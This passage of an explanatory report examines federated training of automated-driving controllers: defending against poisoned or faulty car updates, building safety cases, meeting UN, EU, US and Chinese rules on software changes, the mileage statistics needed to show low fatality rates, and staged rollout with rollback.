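Another option is to add updates in small groups. For example, nine cars could be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with the server receiving the total for each row and each column. If the second row and the third column both test badly, the car where they cross is the likely source. But each car has less privacy because each total combines three updates instead of nine, and an honest car with unusual data could still look suspicious. Garg and colleagues cite FedGT, a method for identifying malicious clients under secure aggregation.

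The server can also limit the effect of any single update. With the one-bit method at $\epsilon=1$, the server decodes every bit as a change of about +0.043 or −0.043, so a malicious car cannot send a change of 5.00. In a round with 26 cars, it can contribute at most 0.0017 to each parameter's average change. The server doesn't need to inspect updates to enforce this limit, but a group of cars pushing in the same direction for many rounds could still do damage.

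The simplest way to catch accidental faults is for the car's software to compare wheel speed with satellite positioning and leave out recordings in which the two disagree. This check doesn't require any private data to leave the vehicle, but an attacker who controls the software could switch it off.

### Attacks when the manufacturer controls the software

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls 10% to 25% of the clients and can send any update. In a fleet of a million cars, 10% is 100,000 cars. Breaking into that many cars one at a time is implausible, because manufacturers decide what software runs in their vehicles and cybersecurity regulation requires them to protect it. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which found that several poisoning attacks did much less harm under realistic conditions than in earlier tests.

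A large fleet also dilutes a small attack if the server limits the size of each update. If an attacker controls 100 of a million cars and the server selects 10,000 per round, a round includes one malicious car on average, and its update makes up one ten-thousandth of the combined update. Without a size limit, that car could still ruin the combined update by sending an extremely large number.

Attackers could also try to influence what cars record without touching their software. When Garg and colleagues tested a trigger in a real scene, with a person by a road holding up a screen that showed the pattern, the poisoned model predicted a turn in the wrong direction. The screen only activated a fault already in the model. Planting that fault had required changing the recorded paths as well as the images, which nobody can do from the roadside.

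A flaw in software that all the cars share is a more serious threat, because robust aggregation relies on an honest majority and such a flaw could let an attacker compromise most of the fleet at once. However, an attacker with that much access might be able to interfere with the cars' driving directly. Poisoning would then be slower, and its main advantage would be that it is harder to detect.

A shared fault is more likely than an attack. Suppose a calibration error makes three of five cars send updates of 0.30, while the two healthy cars send 0.11 and 0.12. The median is 0.30, and a distance filter would discard the healthy cars' updates as outliers. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by comparing updates across vehicle models, production dates and software versions, as long as secure aggregation still gives it a separate total for each group.

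Manufacturers have less control when the clients are other companies, as in FedE2E. Each company runs its own software and may account for a third of the global model, so one company's labelling mistake could do as much damage as a deliberate attack. However, companies can audit one another and agree on shared tests, which would be impractical with a million car owners.

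## Approving a controller that keeps changing

A manufacturer has to show that a federated controller is safe enough before putting it on the road. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case describes one particular controller, but federated training produces a new one every round.

### What a safety case must show

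A safety case starts with a claim, such as "on dry motorways, at up to 110 km/h, this controller is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver". New UN rules on automated driving use that human benchmark, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer then divides the claim into smaller ones that it can support with evidence. For a speed controller they might include the following:

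- The controller is stable on every type of vehicle that will use it, whether empty or fully loaded.
- It keeps a safe gap when the car in front brakes hard.
- Its training covered the roads and weather in the stated use.
- If it fails, another system can bring the car to a safe stop.
- The manufacturer will find out if any of these claims stops being true.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Calculations and track tests can support the stability claim, but the hard-braking claim needs closed-loop tests. A low average speed error does not support either one. An assessor looks for gaps between evidence and claim, such as braking tests that used only new tyres.

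Approval depends on the stated use as much as on the controller. This use, called the operational design domain, covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. A manufacturer that lacks evidence about how the controller performs in snow can exclude snow, provided the car can recognise it and stop safely.

### Unseen data and unrepeatable training

An assessor of a centrally trained controller can ask for the wet-road recordings used in training, count them and check their labels. In federated training, those recordings stay in the cars, which may soon overwrite them. The cars can report totals, such as hours driven in rain, but a car with a faulty rain sensor would report the wrong total, and nobody could check it against the images. After a crash, engineers also can't search the training data for recordings that led the controller to brake late.

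The manufacturer can partly make up for this with its own test set, recorded with consent and kept out of training. The safety case then relies more on how the finished controller performs than on what it learned from. But the test set contains only situations that the manufacturer managed to record.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning a network changes its weights, which makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. Every federated round does the same. A small change in the weights often has little effect on driving, but the manufacturer has to show this for each new version.

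The trained controller also depends on which uploads arrive, as in the three-car example near the start. A manufacturer could therefore run the same code on the same recordings twice and get two different controllers. Approving the training procedure once would not show that every controller it produces is safe.

Storing every update would make a training run repeatable, and the storage would cost a manufacturer little, even for the 87 terabytes of Inception updates in the earlier example. But stored updates can reveal private data, and under secure aggregation the server never has the individual updates to store.

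Much of the difficulty goes away if the manufacturer stops training, freezes one version and seeks approval for it. Engineers can test a frozen controller repeatedly, however it was trained, but they still can't inspect the training data.

### Four safety standards

Two car safety standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic components, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's own limitations (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). For example, ISO 26262 applies if a processor fault corrupts a braking command, while ISO 21448 applies if the processor works perfectly but the neural network brakes too late because it learned little about wet roads.

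ISO 26262 suits the brakes, the fallback controller and the computer that runs the neural network. It suits the neural network less well, because the standard relies on tracing each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it. An engineer can trace an acceleration limit to a line of code, but not to particular parameters of a steering network.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazards. The sorting is valid for only one version of a federated controller. A motorway merge that last month's version handled well may be hazardous with this month's, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as test the intended improvement. A large fleet should meet unknown hazards sooner than a few test cars would, but engineers also need a description of what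 happened, which a parameter update doesn't contain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends safety work to the data by having developers specify what the data must cover, check them for gaps and errors, and maintain them. It also calls for monitoring after release and a safety argument for the AI component. With federated data, the manufacturer would have to run the data checks inside each car and trust the summaries the cars send back.

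UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists the subjects that a safety case must address and requires independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that warn when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold. Of the four, it fits a changing controller best, because it treats the safety case as something to revise when the system or its surroundings change. It doesn't specify how many miles or tests are enough, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same controller.

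Just before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Ullrich and colleagues judged that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in covering data and the full life cycle of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 narrows that gap, but it contains no ready method for a training set spread over a million cars.

### Rules on software changes

Standards are mostly voluntary, but regulations determine what a manufacturer may install. In much of the world, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes many of the technical rules, and countries well beyond Europe also apply them.

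UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates. It defines software to include data as well as instructions, so new network parameters count as software. According to a summary by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, the manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it affects any approved requirement. The record must also confirm that the update was adequately verified and validated. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update under its own certified process.

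A car that installed the global model after every round would break this rule unless someone had verified each version first. It is less clear whether a car that adapts its own copy and drives with it would break the rule, because the regulation defines an update as a package used to upgrade software, and local training involves no package.

A separate rule on cyber security, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires manufacturers to assess and manage threats to their vehicles, including threats from supporting servers. A federated server is clearly a supporting server, so the risk assessment should cover poisoned updates and hidden faults. However, securing an update does not ensure that the controller in it drives well.

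The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), go further. They require compliance with both UN regulations, a certified safety management system, and evidence that the risk is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A manufacturer therefore can't use a good average to offset a dangerous weakness in one scenario. For example, when another vehicle cuts in and the car is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if it has at least 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres, before impact. Manufacturers may use simulation if they show that it matches physical tests, but it can't replace the required physical tests.

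The regulation mentions continuous learning only briefly, requiring the manufacturer to document how it processes the data. Other provisions limit what a learning car could do. The software identification must change when a new version alters a function the regulation covers. After an incident, investigators must be able to tell which software was running. If a million cars each had a personal controller, the manufacturer would have to track a million versions.

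These EU approvals have so far been limited to 1,500 registrations a year of each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes this limit and begins to lift it for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. Driver assistance, where a human remains responsible, comes under separate rules such as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has sections on software identification and changes to an approved vehicle.

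The UN's regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, was still a draft in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum voted for the rules in June. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

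According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of documents from the negotiations, the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This approach leaves more room for new kinds of controller, but authorities will have to judge complex safety arguments. The accompanying global technical regulation, for countries such as the United States and China, has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country would decide through its own process whether to adopt it.

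The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, doesn't approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving is in force. A manufacturer can therefore send a new controller to its whole fleet without asking NHTSA first. If it later finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles, but the repair can be an over-the-air update. States can add conditions. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless cars and suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and changes after deployment among the possible topics.

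China is stricter about updates. Its industry ministry's 2021 guidance forbids manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. A defect remains subject to recall even if an update can fix it. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the ministry is also preparing mandatory standards with detailed requirements for automated driving. The standards had reached the approval stage by June (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026).

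| Rules | Who must review a new controller before cars use it |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer, and the authority if the update affects an approval |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | The same, with specific safety evidence for the driving system |
| US federal rules | No authority; the manufacturer is responsible for compliance and defects |
| China | The industry ministry, for automated driving functions |

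Only the US federal rules would let a manufacturer install every new global model without involving an authority. Even there, skipping internal review would be unwise, because the manufacturer would be responsible for any defect.

### 250 million miles without a death

Road deaths are the most serious outcome and among the hardest to measure. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ miles without a death, set that chance to 5%:

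$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, and its estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.06. The table shows the driving needed to bring the bound down to each rate, assuming a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day.

| Rate to match, per 100 million miles | Miles without a death | Days for 3,000 cars |
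|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (2024) | 250 million | 556 |
| 1.06 (first half of 2025) | 283 million | 629 |
| 0.60 (half the 2024 rate) | 500 million | 1,111 |

The last row may be the fairest comparison with a competent and careful driver, because the national rate includes drunk drivers, speeding and old cars. The national rate also includes motorcycles and every kind of road, so a company that operates only on city streets needs a local benchmark instead.

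If the company replaces its controller every week, each version covers only 3.15 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on a version's fatality rate is about 95 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 80 times the 2024 rate. A weekly version could be very safe, but it would not be driven far enough to demonstrate that.

The test is also hard to pass. A controller exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. After one death, the company would need about 395 million miles in total to reach the same bound.

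The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Showing that a controller meets this limit takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. If the 3,000 cars average 30 miles per hour, they drive a total of 15,000 hours a day and need 2,000 days to reach 30 million.

A fleet of a million customers' cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, could cover the miles much faster, reaching 250 million in about eight days. But a controller twice as dangerous as the average driver would kill about six people in that time. If humans were supervising, the death rate would reflect their interventions as well as the controller's driving.

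Less serious events are more frequent, so a fleet can be assessed on them sooner. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles (an invented figure), the 3,000-car fleet could show that it was no worse after a week with none. Near misses are more common still. In research that the European Commission presented to the UN working group in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time when judged by following distance (a score of 0.883). Such measures can quickly show that a new version follows too closely. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because a controller could have fewer near misses overall and still fail in rare situations that cause deaths.

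### Evidence from simulation and earlier versions

Engineers can focus simulation on dangerous moments. If one mile in 10,000 contains a serious conflict, such as a car pulling out, 250 million miles contain 25,000 such miles. Simulating only those takes far less computing, but engineers need to know how often each conflict happens on real roads and how people would react. Running more simulated miles also can't show how the controller handles a hazard the simulator leaves out, such as black ice.

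Earlier versions are another source of evidence, and Waymo's published crash statistics already combine miles from many software releases. A simple method gives old miles a weight $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=n_{\text{new}}+a\,n_{\text{old}}$$

With 200 million death-free miles from earlier versions and a weight of 0.5, the new version starts with credit for 100 million. It needs another 150 million, which would take 3,000 cars 333 days. A higher weight would reduce that time, but statistics alone can't justify it. The old miles are good evidence about parts that haven't changed, such as the brakes and sensors, but poor evidence about a defect introduced by the new controller.

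It is more convincing to look at where the two versions behave differently. If the new version behaves differently on a fraction $f$ of miles, its death rate satisfies

$$r_{\text{new}}\le r_{\text{old}}+f\,r_{\text{diff}}$$

where $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the new version's death rate on the miles where its behaviour differs. Suppose these are 0.1% of all miles, and the manufacturer will accept an increase of at most 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate on the differing miles must then be below 1.2 per million, which takes 2.5 million such miles without a death to show. The 3,000 cars drive only about 3,150 of them a week, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulation.

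This argument is stronger when changes are small, and it depends on a good estimate of $f$. Comparing commands on old recordings could miss differences that grow once the new controller is driving. The argument also offers no protection against a defect that the old version already had.

### One defect in every car

Cars that share a global model also share its faults, so two of them are more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake at the same place on the same day.

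In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Minutes later, a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed a recall with NHTSA covering 444 vehicles.

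Shared software also made the repair fast. None of the cars needed new parts, and correcting 444 human drivers would have been far harder. But a software fix can be incomplete. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after the company updated its software.

Neither case involved federated training. A centrally trained model would spread a defect as widely as a federated one, though the defect's cause would be easier to trace.

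A defect is likely to cause a crash sooner in a larger fleet. If a new version of the controller has a fault that causes a crash once every 10 million miles, one car driving 12,000 miles a year would go more than 800 years between such crashes on average. A million cars would have about three a day. Without a quick way to stop using the new version, those crashes would continue until engineers found and tested a remedy. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures.

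A manufacturer could keep two different controllers in service, so that a defect in one affected only part of the fleet. It would then have to test and approve both, and each would learn from fewer cars unless they shared training.

### Releasing a new version in stages

A manufacturer can keep the benefits of federated training by separating the model that learns from the model that drives. A practical process has six steps:

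1. **Train.** Cars train a copy that has no control over the vehicle. The server records the software versions and, where privacy allows, which groups of cars contributed.
2. **Freeze.** Engineers choose one global model, give it a unique identification and stop changing it.
3. **Test.** They repeat every earlier closed-loop test, add new ones, and check stability on each type of vehicle. Track tests follow.
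4. **Run silently.** The new controller computes commands in customers' cars while the old one drives.
5. **Release gradually.** A small share of the fleet uses the new version first, then a larger share.
6. **Roll back.** If something goes wrong, the cars return to the previous version.

Silent running suits a federated fleet because each car can compare the two controllers itself and report only how often they disagreed. However, it is an open-loop test, so it doesn't show where the new controller's commands would have led. Engineers can recreate a disagreement in a simulator, but they need a recording of it and may have to ask the car's owner for permission to upload one. The car also needs enough computing power to run both controllers at once.

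To release a new version gradually, the manufacturer has to choose how many cars get it first. The table uses the million-car fleet and a defect that causes a crash every 10 million miles on average. The cars with the new version have to drive about 30 million miles for there to be a 95% chance of at least one such crash.

| Share of fleet with the new version | Time for a 95% chance of seeing the defect | Further crashes if rollback takes two days |
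|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 days | 0.07 |
| 10% | 9 days | 0.7 |
| 100% | 22 hours | 6.6 |

A small first stage limits the damage after the first crash but takes a long time to reveal a rare defect. Two weeks at 1% would have only about a 37% chance of revealing this one. The first stage is best at catching common faults, such as harsh braking on one type of van, and a later, larger stage has to catch rarer ones. The first vehicles should vary in type, load and the roads they use. If the manufacturer picks those with the best connections, it will learn little about mountain roads, where connections are often poor.

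Manufacturers also need to plan for rollback. UN Regulation 156 requires that a car can restore its previous software, or reach a safe state, after a failed or interrupted update. But a controller can drive badly even if its update installed correctly, so the manufacturer needs a way to withdraw the update. Each car should store the previous version, since a car in a tunnel or an underground garage can't download it. The old version must still be legal to use, and it may have the fault that the new one fixed. In that case, it may be safer to restrict where or when the controller can drive.

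The server also has to return to an earlier saved model. If it continues training from the faulty global model, the next version may inherit the defect. Engineers need to work out which later updates they can still use, and then train again.

These steps slow adaptation. Suppose training takes one week, freezing and testing two, silent running two, and the 1% and 10% stages two each. The rest of the fleet then gets the new version nine weeks after training starts, so a version trained on the first snow in late November reaches most cars at the end of January. Zeng and colleagues' figure of a fraction of a second covers only the computation during training. Working on several versions at once allows more frequent releases, but training for each version then starts before the previous one has been proven on the road.

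Some adaptation can stay fast because it needs no new approval. A fixed, approved network can change the speed controller's gains from moment to moment, within limits that engineers have tested and with a safety filter in place. An authority could also approve a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and the tests they must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

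Such a plan would be easiest to write for a controller with three gains, because an authority can set limits on them and check each new version against those limits. An end-to-end model has no such short list of numbers. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, citing their opaque decisions and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding causes after an accident.
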